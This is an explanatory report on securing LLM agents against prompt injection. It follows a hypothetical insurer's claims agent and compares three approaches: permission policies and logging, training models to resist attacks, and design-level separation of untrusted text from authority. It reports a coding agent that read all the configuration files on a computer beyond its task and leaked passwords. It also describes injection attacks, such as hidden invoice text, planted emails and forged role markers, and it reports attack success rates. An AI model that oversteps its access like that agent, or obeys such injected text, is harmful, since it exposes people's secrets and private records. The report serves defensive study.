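An agent can also send secrets to outsiders while trying to do its job. In November 2026 NordLayer, which sells security products, reported that a coding agent had repeatedly sent passwords to an outside AI service. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that the agent read entire configuration files across ten sessions, exposing passwords for live systems and credentials for human-resources software. During one routine code review, an agent couldn't find the configuration file it needed, so it read all the settings stored on the computer, including working passwords.

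Reading a file can be enough to leak it, because the language model usually runs on another company's servers and the scaffolding sends the file's contents there as part of the context. If the file contains passwords, those servers receive them too, even though the programmer sees only an agent reading a local file.

A plausible explanation for the repetition is that a new session starts with a new context, so a warning from the previous session has no effect unless the scaffolding has saved it and includes it again. Udinmwen's article emphasises the agent's "confession" that it had leaked secrets. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model can produce a confession to something that didn't happen. A record of the data that left the computer would be more reliable.

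Whether such a leak does harm depends on what the recipient does with the data. The security company Dragos tested this by sending nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys to AI providers between July and November 2026. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these credentials, so any use meant someone had seen the prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers was exposed. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys to Amazon cloud accounts, tested some within hours, and then used them for tens of thousands of requests.

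Dragos also found resellers that could read and keep customers' prompts, and some providers that appeared to ignore privacy settings, including a setting meant to prevent storage. These findings don't show that every provider is careless, and an insurer could choose a more secure one. But if another company hosts the claims agent's model, each lookup sends a member's diagnoses to that company, even when the claim is genuine and the agent makes no mistake.

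## The case for access control, logging and data-loss prevention

The former husband's letter works because the claims agent's database account can read all 2 million records. If the account could read only his own record, the agent would have nothing about his former wife to send him, even if his hidden text deceived the model. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. He says that controls on a model's behaviour make bad outcomes rarer but never rule them out, whereas an organisation owns its documents, systems and credentials and can decide which of them the agent reaches.

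### Treating the model as untrusted

David C starts from the worst case, in which an attacker can make a model use any of its tools and so do as much harm as someone with direct access to them. He therefore wants developers to concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system" and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, took the same position in its reply to NIST's request for information. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a "security box" around the agent. The box is outside the model, applies fixed rules, and covers every interaction between the agent and the outside world. The last condition is demanding because an attacker can steal data through a single unprotected channel.

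Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, write that "the model is never the control." The line comes from guidance they wrote in 2026 with three AWS specialists for companies that run or are building agents, and is quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

Kiteworks' *Why System Prompts Are Not Compliance Controls* adds two practical arguments. The same standing instructions may produce different behaviour after a vendor updates the model, even if the insurer has not changed them. And when a model disregards an instruction, the log usually contains nothing to distinguish the result from authorised work. Kiteworks gives the example of an agent that has access to 10,000 patient records and is instructed to read three, but nothing prevents it from opening the others.

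Kiteworks sells the kind of gateway it recommends, and AWS sells AgentCore, a set of services for running agents that includes a policy engine. Both profit if customers distrust the model and buy controls to put around it. The NCSC has no such product, and David C reached a similar conclusion based on how models process text. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the vendors, although their claims about their own products need independent evidence.

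### Identity and delegated authority

Under this approach, protection starts before the model reads the letter. The insurer gives the claims agent its own identity instead of letting it share an account with other software or use an employee's login. Staff can then see which actions were the agent's and revoke its access without disrupting anyone else.

An agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a secret key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect poorly. AWS's *Agentic security*, by Rittenhouse, recommends temporary, narrowly scoped credentials and a traceable chain of authorisation for every action.

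For the claims agent, that could mean one credential per claim. When the insurer opens the man's case, its case system issues a credential that names the agent, the case and the department responsible, and expires after fifteen minutes. The system signs the credential cryptographically, so any alteration makes it invalid. The scaffolding attaches the credential to each tool call, and the model does not write any of it.

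This separates facts the insurer has established from values the model has produced. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses a retailer's agent as an example. A customer's membership tier comes from a signed token, so the model can't invent it. The quantity in an order comes from the model's tool call and could be anything. A rule can safely test values from the model against the established facts.

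The scheme fails if the insurer builds the credential from untrusted text. If the case system copies the membership number from the top of each letter, the man could write his former wife's number there, and the agent would receive a valid credential for her record. The insurer needs another source for the number, such as the account a member logged in to when submitting the claim, or a clerk who has checked the sender's identity.

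Systems also have to check permissions at every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a customer-support agent whose organisation grants it broad access at start-up and then relies on stored approvals. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use those approvals to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check.

### Limiting what reaches the model

Rittenhouse and Johnson want the limits to apply when the agent retrieves data. The query should run through the company's existing access system with the permissions of the person the agent is working for, and software should filter the results before they reach the model's context. The agent shouldn't be able to open a record that this person can't open in the ordinary application.

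At the insurer, the database could add a condition to every query from the agent that limits the results to rows belonging to the member named in the credential. A request for "all members with this surname" would then return at most one record. Leaving another member's diagnosis out of the context is safer than instructing the model not to mention it.

Assistants such as Copilot search with an employee's permissions, so this approach works only as well as those permissions are set. Many companies have folders that too many people can open, and nobody notices until a search tool starts reading them. Shashanka advises correcting this oversharing before connecting an assistant.

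Masking applies the same idea within a record. To decide whether to pay for physiotherapy, the claims agent needs the member's cover, the relevant treatment and past claims, but not a full card number. The database can return the last four digits or omit the field. If the payment system fills in the account details later, neither the model nor the company that hosts it handles them.

### A policy for the claims agent

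Rittenhouse and Johnson call denying tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. The policy engine refuses every request unless a written rule permits it. They name two ways to do this at scale: Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine.

A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who may do what to which resource) and usually a condition. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds only when the user is John and the amount is below 500 dollars. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar denies the request, regardless of the rules' order.

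The claims agent needs only two permissions. In plain pseudocode, its policy could look like this:

```
Refuse every tool call unless a rule below permits it.

case = the case named in the agent's signed credential

PERMIT read_record(member)
    IF case is open
    AND member = case.member

PERMIT send_email(to, text)
    IF case is open
    AND to = the email address on file for case.member
```

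Suppose the man's membership number is 4417, his former wife's is 9082, and his claim is case 7731. The model first requests `read_record(4417)`. The engine verifies the credential, looks up case 7731 in the insurer's case system, and finds that the case is open and belongs to member 4417. The membership numbers match, so the scaffolding runs the query.

The model then follows the hidden text and requests `read_record(9082)`. The first rule doesn't permit this, because 9082 is not the member in case 7731, and the second rule covers a different tool. Because no rule permits the request, the engine refuses it, records the refusal and returns an error to the model. Rewording the invoice wouldn't change the result, because the engine compares two numbers and never reads the invoice.

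The rules also support each other. If the man managed to open a case under his former wife's number, the agent could read her record, but it could email the decision only to her. To receive it himself, he would need to change her address, and the rules give the agent no tool for that.

This protection makes some honest claims harder. A member with a new email address has to update it through another channel before the insurer can reply. The rule also blocks a parent who claims for a child, because it permits only one record per case. The insurer could let the agent read the records of everyone the policyholder's contract covers, but the agent could then read the former wife's record again if nobody had removed her from an old contract. The engine applies both versions of the rule correctly, and the outcome depends on how well the insurer maintains its data.

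Rules are easy to get wrong as they accumulate. In an example from AWS, a discount applies to orders of at least 50 items but excludes limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis software turns both versions into mathematical formulas and reports that the new one permits more. It can't determine whether the company intended this, so someone still has to read the report.

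AgentCore's gateway also leaves a tool off the list it gives the agent if the policy would block every possible call to that tool. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of the policy engine, so an insurer can buy this kind of control instead of building it.

### When the task changes with every request

The insurer can write two rules in advance because the claims agent does one job. A general assistant is harder to restrict because nobody knows its tasks beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then asks for a summary. Only the first task requires write access, and only to one comment box. Agents that work by clicking and typing are also hard to restrict because a rule about mouse clicks can't easily distinguish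 posting a comment from deleting a project.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem of changing tasks by having a language model write the rules and ordinary software enforce them. Progent sits between an agent and its tools, so developers don't need to redesign the agent, whereas they would for CaMeL, a system that separates untrusted text from authority.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. Progent handles the request as follows:

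1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes permission to read emails and post messages. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes that messages may go only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
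4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the policy-writing model too, the model may propose permission to send email. That would be another expansion, and the approver can reject it.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than a language model, to check whether a policy change would expand an agent's permissions. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here, it looks for a tool call that the new policy permits and the old one does not. The new policy takes effect automatically only if no such call exists, so the agent's permissions can't grow without approval.

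Shi and colleagues tested Progent on agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attack scenarios that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first AgentDojo policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

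A simpler defence, which removed entire tools the task didn't seem to need, blocked fewer attacks and interfered with more work. The claims agent, for example, always needs its email tool, so the protection has to come from limiting who it can email.

Results on a benchmark's own attacks should be treated with caution, because other defences did badly when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. Progent's enforcement is less exposed, because rewording an injected text doesn't change how the software compares a tool call with a rule. But the model that writes its policies reads untrusted text, and an attacker could keep trying to manipulate it that way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Approval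 guards against a loosened policy only if the approver recognises a bad request.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped all of them. For an agent with one well-understood job, an insurer would do better to write the rules itself.

### What may leave, and who approves it

A rule about email recipients doesn't cover image addresses or the DNS lookups that Zenity used against Salesforce. The insurer can close those routes by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose network connections the insurer controls. A firewall would allow connections only to a short list of servers, such as the database, the mail server and the model's host, and the agent's computer would look up only those servers' names. The list needs to be short because a permitted service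 may make requests of its own, as Bing did in the ReLeak attack on Copilot.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC included sandboxing in the interim advice it published in August 2026, after several incidents of AI models taking unsanctioned or unintended actions.

DLP inspects data that is about to leave by a permitted route. The insurer can't block all health information, because decision letters contain diagnoses. It could have the DLP tool extract every name and membership number from an outgoing letter and hold the letter if any of them belongs to someone outside the case. This check would catch the former wife's number, but it would miss her treatment history if the letter didn't identify her.

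DLP should also be independent of the other controls. According to Kiteworks, a coding error in February 2026 disabled both Copilot's sensitivity labels and its DLP rules because they belonged to the same platform.

Some actions are too serious to leave to rules. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that a person review every high-impact action, however confident the system is, and that low-impact, high-confidence actions run unattended. AWS warns against asking for approval too often, because reviewers start to approve requests by reflex and then take the blame for the result. It suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next, then relaxing approval for one type of action at a time if the record supports it.

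The claims agent sends an email for every claim, so having someone approve each one would cause this fatigue. The policy can handle ordinary emails and leave the exceptions to staff. If a claimant in hospital asks the insurer to send the decision to her daughter, the engine will reject the unfamiliar address, and an employee can phone the claimant to check.

### Logs and failed tool calls

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an attacker who takes over a procurement agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A useful log therefore has to record more than the agent's name and the fact that an action succeeded. For the refused lookup in case 7731, an entry could contain the following:

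| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 |
| User or authoriser | Claims department, for case 7731 |
| Agent identity | Claims agent, with the number of its temporary credential |
| Tool and arguments | `read_record(9082)` |
| Data touched | None |
| Decision | Refused, because no rule permits it |
| Source of triggering content | Letter and PDF invoice for case 7731, both untrusted |

The last field can list the untrusted documents in the context but cannot identify which one was responsible. An investigator can still start with those documents, and might find further attempts by searching other cases for the same invoice.

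David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. The insurer might keep that sensitive text in a separate store that few people can open, and use record numbers in the everyday log.

The agent must not be able to alter the logs, just as a company wouldn't let employees edit their own audit logs. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend immutable storage, which doesn't permit changes. Another method reveals tampering by adding a short code to each entry, calculated from the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match.

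David C also advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so the failures may reveal it early. The man doesn't know the name of the insurer's lookup tool or the wording that will persuade the model. His first invoices might lead the model to make calls with missing arguments or to request records outside the case.

This kind of monitoring depends on tight permissions. Under the two-rule policy, the system refuses a lookup of the former wife's record instead of allowing it like any other. The refusal is a much clearer signal than a successful lookup, because an agent that handles one case at a time should rarely ask for another member's record.

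Innocent mistakes also cause refusals, so staff need to know what is normal. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data, starting with the riskiest agents, before tuning the detection rules. The drawback, as Help Net Security points out, is that these agents are already running during that month. Denying access by default doesn't require this data, which is a good reason to introduce it first.

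### Stopping the agent

If the log shows that something is wrong, the insurer has to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. Rittenhouse and Johnson want four things to happen at once:

- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block its outbound connections;
- disable its tools and preserve its current state for investigators;
- restrict access to the data and record more detail.

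They also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it passes a set threshold. At the insurer, the threshold might be three refused lookups in one case. The agent can act in milliseconds, so waiting for an employee to read an alert could be far too slow. In August, the NCSC also advised organisations to maintain an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

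Revoking an agent's access doesn't recall the emails it has already sent, and leaves the insurer with a queue of claims that people must process by hand. An insurer that no longer has enough trained staff to process them will hesitate to revoke access.

### What permissions cannot judge

Permissions limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they apply regardless of an action's purpose. Sometimes a narrower permission solves the problem. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the evidence because its organisation gave it write access to every file, more access than it needed to install patches.

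Other attacks need only the access that the task requires. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop these, and give the example of a seller tricking a shopping agent into preferring one product among several valid options. Likewise, a claims agent that approves a false claim because of a forged invoice still reads the right record and emails the right person.

An agent can expose private information even when it reads only the records it is permitted to read. Suppose a father submits an insurance claim for his child after separating from the child's mother. The agent has to read the child's record and reply to him. If it followed a hidden instruction to include the name of the clinic the child now attends, the father might learn roughly where the mother has moved. The insurer could mask the clinic's name, but some claims depend on where the treatment took place.

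For this reason, even the strongest advocates of infrastructure controls keep some safeguards that involve the model. AWS sells classifiers that screen for prompt injection, and expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules. David C recommends marking untrusted text to make attacks harder. They accept that these measures will sometimes fail, and want permissions narrow enough that the insurer can tolerate the result.

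## The case for making the model itself resist

Permissions can't stop the claims agent from naming a child's new clinic in a letter to the father, because proper and improper uses of the access an agent needs often differ only in their purpose. Catching that mistake requires some understanding of what the letter is for. A decision about physiotherapy costs has to state the treatment and the amount, but rarely where the child goes for it. A clerk would know this, and a good enough model could work it out from the claim.

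Training the model to resist also protects organisations that configure their agents badly. Many will never write a policy like the insurer's two rules, and some will let an agent access every record and email anyone. If the vendor has trained the model to ignore instructions in invoices, all of these organisations get some protection without doing anything. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers usually regard training as the most reliable kind of defence because the resistance is part of the model and doesn't depend on an external wrapper.

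Training the model to resist attacks also leaves the agent free to adapt. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) complain in *AGENTSYS* that controls around the model typically provide security by fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance or restricting which tools the agent can use. These limits hamper general assistants and browser agents the most.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading practitioners of this approach, don't claim that it is enough on its own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and concedes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to check its requests for confirmation, neither of which depends on the model's resistance. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls even a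 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk.

### System prompts and trained resistance

Developers can defend a model through training as well as through a system prompt, which contains their standing instructions. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any context, while a system prompt only adds tokens to the context. Critics often treat model-level defence as if it consisted only of a system prompt. Kiteworks and the AWS specialists, for example, both criticised system prompts.

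Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, turned one into the other. For tasks such as summarising a text, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave a model texts containing planted instructions, together with a system prompt telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data.
2. A second model checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those in which the injection had worked anyway.
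3. They trained the model to produce the remaining answers without that system prompt.

After this training, the model tends to ignore planted instructions even if the developer forgets to ask for it.

A warning in the system prompt helps some models much more than others. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested such a warning on several open models against difficult attacks from AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 3.4% on Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 47.2% to 38.8% on the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the smallest model, the warning made no real difference. An insurer that tested its warning only on Qwen3.5-27B would learn little about how well it works on the other models.

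### Marking outside text

The simplest model-level defence is to label text that came from outside. Spotlighting does this with markers or, as Wen and colleagues note, by re-encoding the untrusted text. On its own, spotlighting barely slowed the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues. Labelling is more useful as a basis for training, since a model can learn to treat text differently according to its label.

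Most current models already take input labelled by role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the user's request and "tool" for the results of tool calls. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training on these roles makes correct labelling a security requirement, because the model gives more influence to text under a privileged label. If the insurer's developer pastes the invoice into the same message as the insurer's instructions, the training will increase the influence of any text an attacker has put in the invoice.

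Attackers also forge role markers. One published attack, ChatInject, made a tool result look like it came from a more privileged role. Well-written software can prevent outside text from creating a real role marker, but an attacker can still write text that resembles one.

### Training an order of priority

Wallace and colleagues proposed that models follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to follow this hierarchy, gives a simple example in which the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse.

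A model that ignored every lower-ranking instruction would be useless, so the training has to cover both instructions that agree with higher-ranking ones and instructions that conflict with them. If the developer has set up a bot to sell cars, it should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar. For instructions that agree, the researchers took requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split them into smaller instructions, and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicts, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

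"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes a method for training a model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant even to kinds of attack absent from the training data, though the model also refused some harmless requests.

For the claims agent, the hidden sentence about billing rules would have the lowest rank, so the model should write the same letter it would have written if the sentence weren't there. The same training could lead it to ignore the request from the claimant in hospital who wants her decision sent to her daughter, so the insurer would have to say in the system prompt that such requests go to a member of staff. This training doesn't cover a forged invoice that contains no instructions, because the model has nothing to disobey.

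Models tend to follow the instruction hierarchy, but Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that even frontier models often violate it. Their remedy, which needs no training, finds the parts of a model where lower-ranking text dominates, then strengthens the influence of the privileged text and weakens that of the conflicting text inside the model as it runs. In controlled tests of conflicting instructions, this raised compliance with the privileged instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. The hierarchies are also still coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trained more than three or four levels. An insurer might want to distinguish a member's letter from an anonymous web page, but both would normally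 reach the model as tool results, at the same level.

### Training on a good answer and a bad one

StruQ, short for structured queries, puts instructions and data in separate slots in the model's input. It then trains the model on inputs with stray instructions in the data slot, so that the model learns to answer only the instruction in the instruction slot. The training minimises the loss −log *p*(good answer), which falls as the good answer becomes more probable.

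Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a weakness in this loss. A language model can produce an astronomical number of different answers, so making one of them more probable does little to suppress any particular other one, including the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. One of its examples looks like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
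| Instruction | Write a Python function for the task in the data |
| Data | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Good answer | A Python function that tests for primes |
| Bad answer | No, dinosaurs are extinct |

The question about dinosaurs comes from elsewhere in the same public dataset, and its original answer serves as the bad answer. A program can therefore build thousands of such examples without anyone writing an attack. The loss for each one is:

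```
loss = -log σ( β·log[p(good)/p0(good)] - β·log[p(bad)/p0(bad)] )
```

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *p0* is the probability given by a frozen copy from before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the good answer twice as probable and the bad answer a thousand times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.38. The loss thus favours the good answer over the bad one, while the comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from changing more than necessary.

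To test the defences, the researchers planted an instruction to print "Hacked" and used optimisation to find extra text that would make the model obey. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack succeeded on 97% of test samples without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

Running an agent is much harder than printing a word, and SecAlign did badly when Chen and a partly different team scaled it up. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before SecAlign training and only 6.2% after it. The training examples had always put the stray instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one AgentDojo task, the last instruction was the user's own request to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, and the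 model returned nothing.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning instead. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as the good and bad examples, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style. The retrained Llama completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the original, although the other models showed no such gain and the researchers couldn't fully explain it. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 1.9% of test cases, down from 14.7%. The training examples were requests such as one for a recipe, with a question about yoga in the data, so it is encouraging that the resistance carried over to agents using tools.

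The model also became better at handling text full of commands, such as an insurer's post. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the original. But an attack optimised against the defended model still succeeded on 47.1% of samples in the "Hacked" test, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues did even better. Chen and colleagues say they haven't solved prompt injection.

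### Training against an attacker that learns

A model can overfit to a fixed set of attacks, just as SecAlign overfitted to the last sentence. The obvious remedy is to keep producing new attacks that work on the current model, which OpenAI did for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attacker wrote a candidate injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revised and retested the text several times before submitting a final version. It had an advantage over criminals, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

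In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

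OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, learns at the same time as the models it attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe each round of training roughly as follows:

1. Software picks a task, a place for the attack, such as one tool result, and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model, studies the result and revises the text.
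3. Automatic checks give GPT-Red no reward if it has changed something a real attacker couldn't control.
4. Software inserts the final injection and lets the defender continue its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. The training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

Without a reward for finishing the task, the defender could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defender improves, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which become the next training examples.

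GPT-Red discovered an attack in which a search result imitated the defending model's reasoning, including a fictitious policy, so that the model continued from it as if it were its own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that early attacks of this type, placed directly in the user's message, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. In a reconstruction of a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Anthropic also rewards its models for refusing instructions injected into simulated web pages. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that human experts consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. OpenAI's result gives reason to doubt that this is still true, although OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

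Even so, training may teach a model to recognise attacks by how they usually look rather than by what they do. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks, keeping the attacker's goal but making each harmful request part of a plausible piece of office work that took effect several steps later. The attacks' success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8% of scenarios, and against TSGuard, a separate guard program, from 8.3% to 54.2%. The trained model held up better than the guard, which supports training, but the hidden text about billing rules is the kind of disguised attack that succeeded more often against both.

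Yang and colleagues' method, CODEL, searches for attacks that the model is slow to detect and trains the model on them. It subtracts 8 points for carrying out the attacker's goal and gives 2 for refusing it, with separate points for progress on the user's task. CODEL reduced the average attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% in their tests.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before an agent begins its reply. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the latest tool result contains an injection.

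Across eight open models, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.93 and 0.98 on kinds of attack, agent instructions and applications that were all absent from their training. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random injected case above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of these models still obeyed many of the injections. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, meaning that the model's internal activity contains information about the attack that doesn't reliably affect what the agent does.

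They tried to close the gap by using the probe as a trigger. When its score passed a threshold, software inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning, directing it to watch for injected instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%, far lower than with the system prompt warning. Inserting the passage every time worked about as well against attacks but interfered with a larger number of ordinary tasks.

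However, a high score doesn't prove that a probe detects injections. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) raised this concern based on a study of a single web agent, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested it on six open models. A simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length, not the model's internal activity, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by learning these patterns.

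When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection and left everything else the same, probes trained the usual way still raised an alarm in a median 80% of cases. The probes also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Adding clean conversations and harmless lookalikes to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 33%, and the improved probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had worked on the agent. Flagging a third of harmless instructions is still too much for an insurer whose letters contain many of them. In applications that weren't in the probes' training data, false alarms stayed low but detection varied by model.

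Neither team trained an attacker to deceive the probe. Dong and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but their search selected texts that fooled the agent. They tried to hide from the probe only by including a sentence that asked the model not to represent the attack internally. The insurer would also need access to the model's hidden states, so it would have to host an open model or rely on a vendor such as Anthropic, which runs probes in its own products.

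### Objections to relying on the model

Kiteworks' complaint that a vendor's update can change a model's behaviour applies to trained resistance as well as to system prompts. OpenAI answers that each recent release has resisted injections better than the one before. Updates also deliver fixes for newly discovered attacks to every customer. But much of the evidence for this improvement comes from OpenAI's own attacker and tests, and past improvement doesn't guarantee that the next release will resist as well. A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant either. Chen and colleagues found that the most capable of three Llama models without defensive training was the easiest to attack. The insurer would have to repeat its own tests on each new version before letting it handle claims.

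Resistance is also probabilistic, so a persistent attacker may eventually get through, but better training can make this much less likely. If each hostile letter has a one in ten thousand chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who sends a hundred has about a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who needs more attempts also gives the insurer more chances to notice. Defenders of this approach can add that a clerk's judgement is fallible too, and that without the model's resistance the clinic's name may have no protection at all.

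The attempts aren't really independent, though, because an attacker can develop an injection elsewhere and get it working before sending it. GPT-Red did this to an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Many organisations use the same few models, so training a model protects all the organisations that use it, but an injection that works at one may also work at many others.

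The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can tell from a model's weights which letters will make it follow an attacker's instructions, whereas anyone who reads the insurer's two rules can see that they forbid looking up the former wife's record. Probes are too easy to misinterpret to solve this problem. OpenAI accepts that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Publishing a model's weights, as Meta-SecAlign's developers did, at least lets outsiders attack it as hard as they like. But such tests give the insurer only a record of the attacks that failed, which may not include the one in the next letter.

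## The case for separating untrusted text from authority by design

On the third view, the insurer should assume that some letter will fool the model, and design the claims agent so that the part that reads letters has no authority to misuse. This doesn't require knowing which letters will fool the model. Ordinary access control grants permission based on who makes a request, but at the insurer the agent makes every request. Under this approach, permission also depends on where the information used in the request came from. For example, the insurer's software could accept the membership number 4417 from its own case system, but refuse the same number if the agent had taken it from a letter.

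*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings.

### Two simple rules

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

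- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

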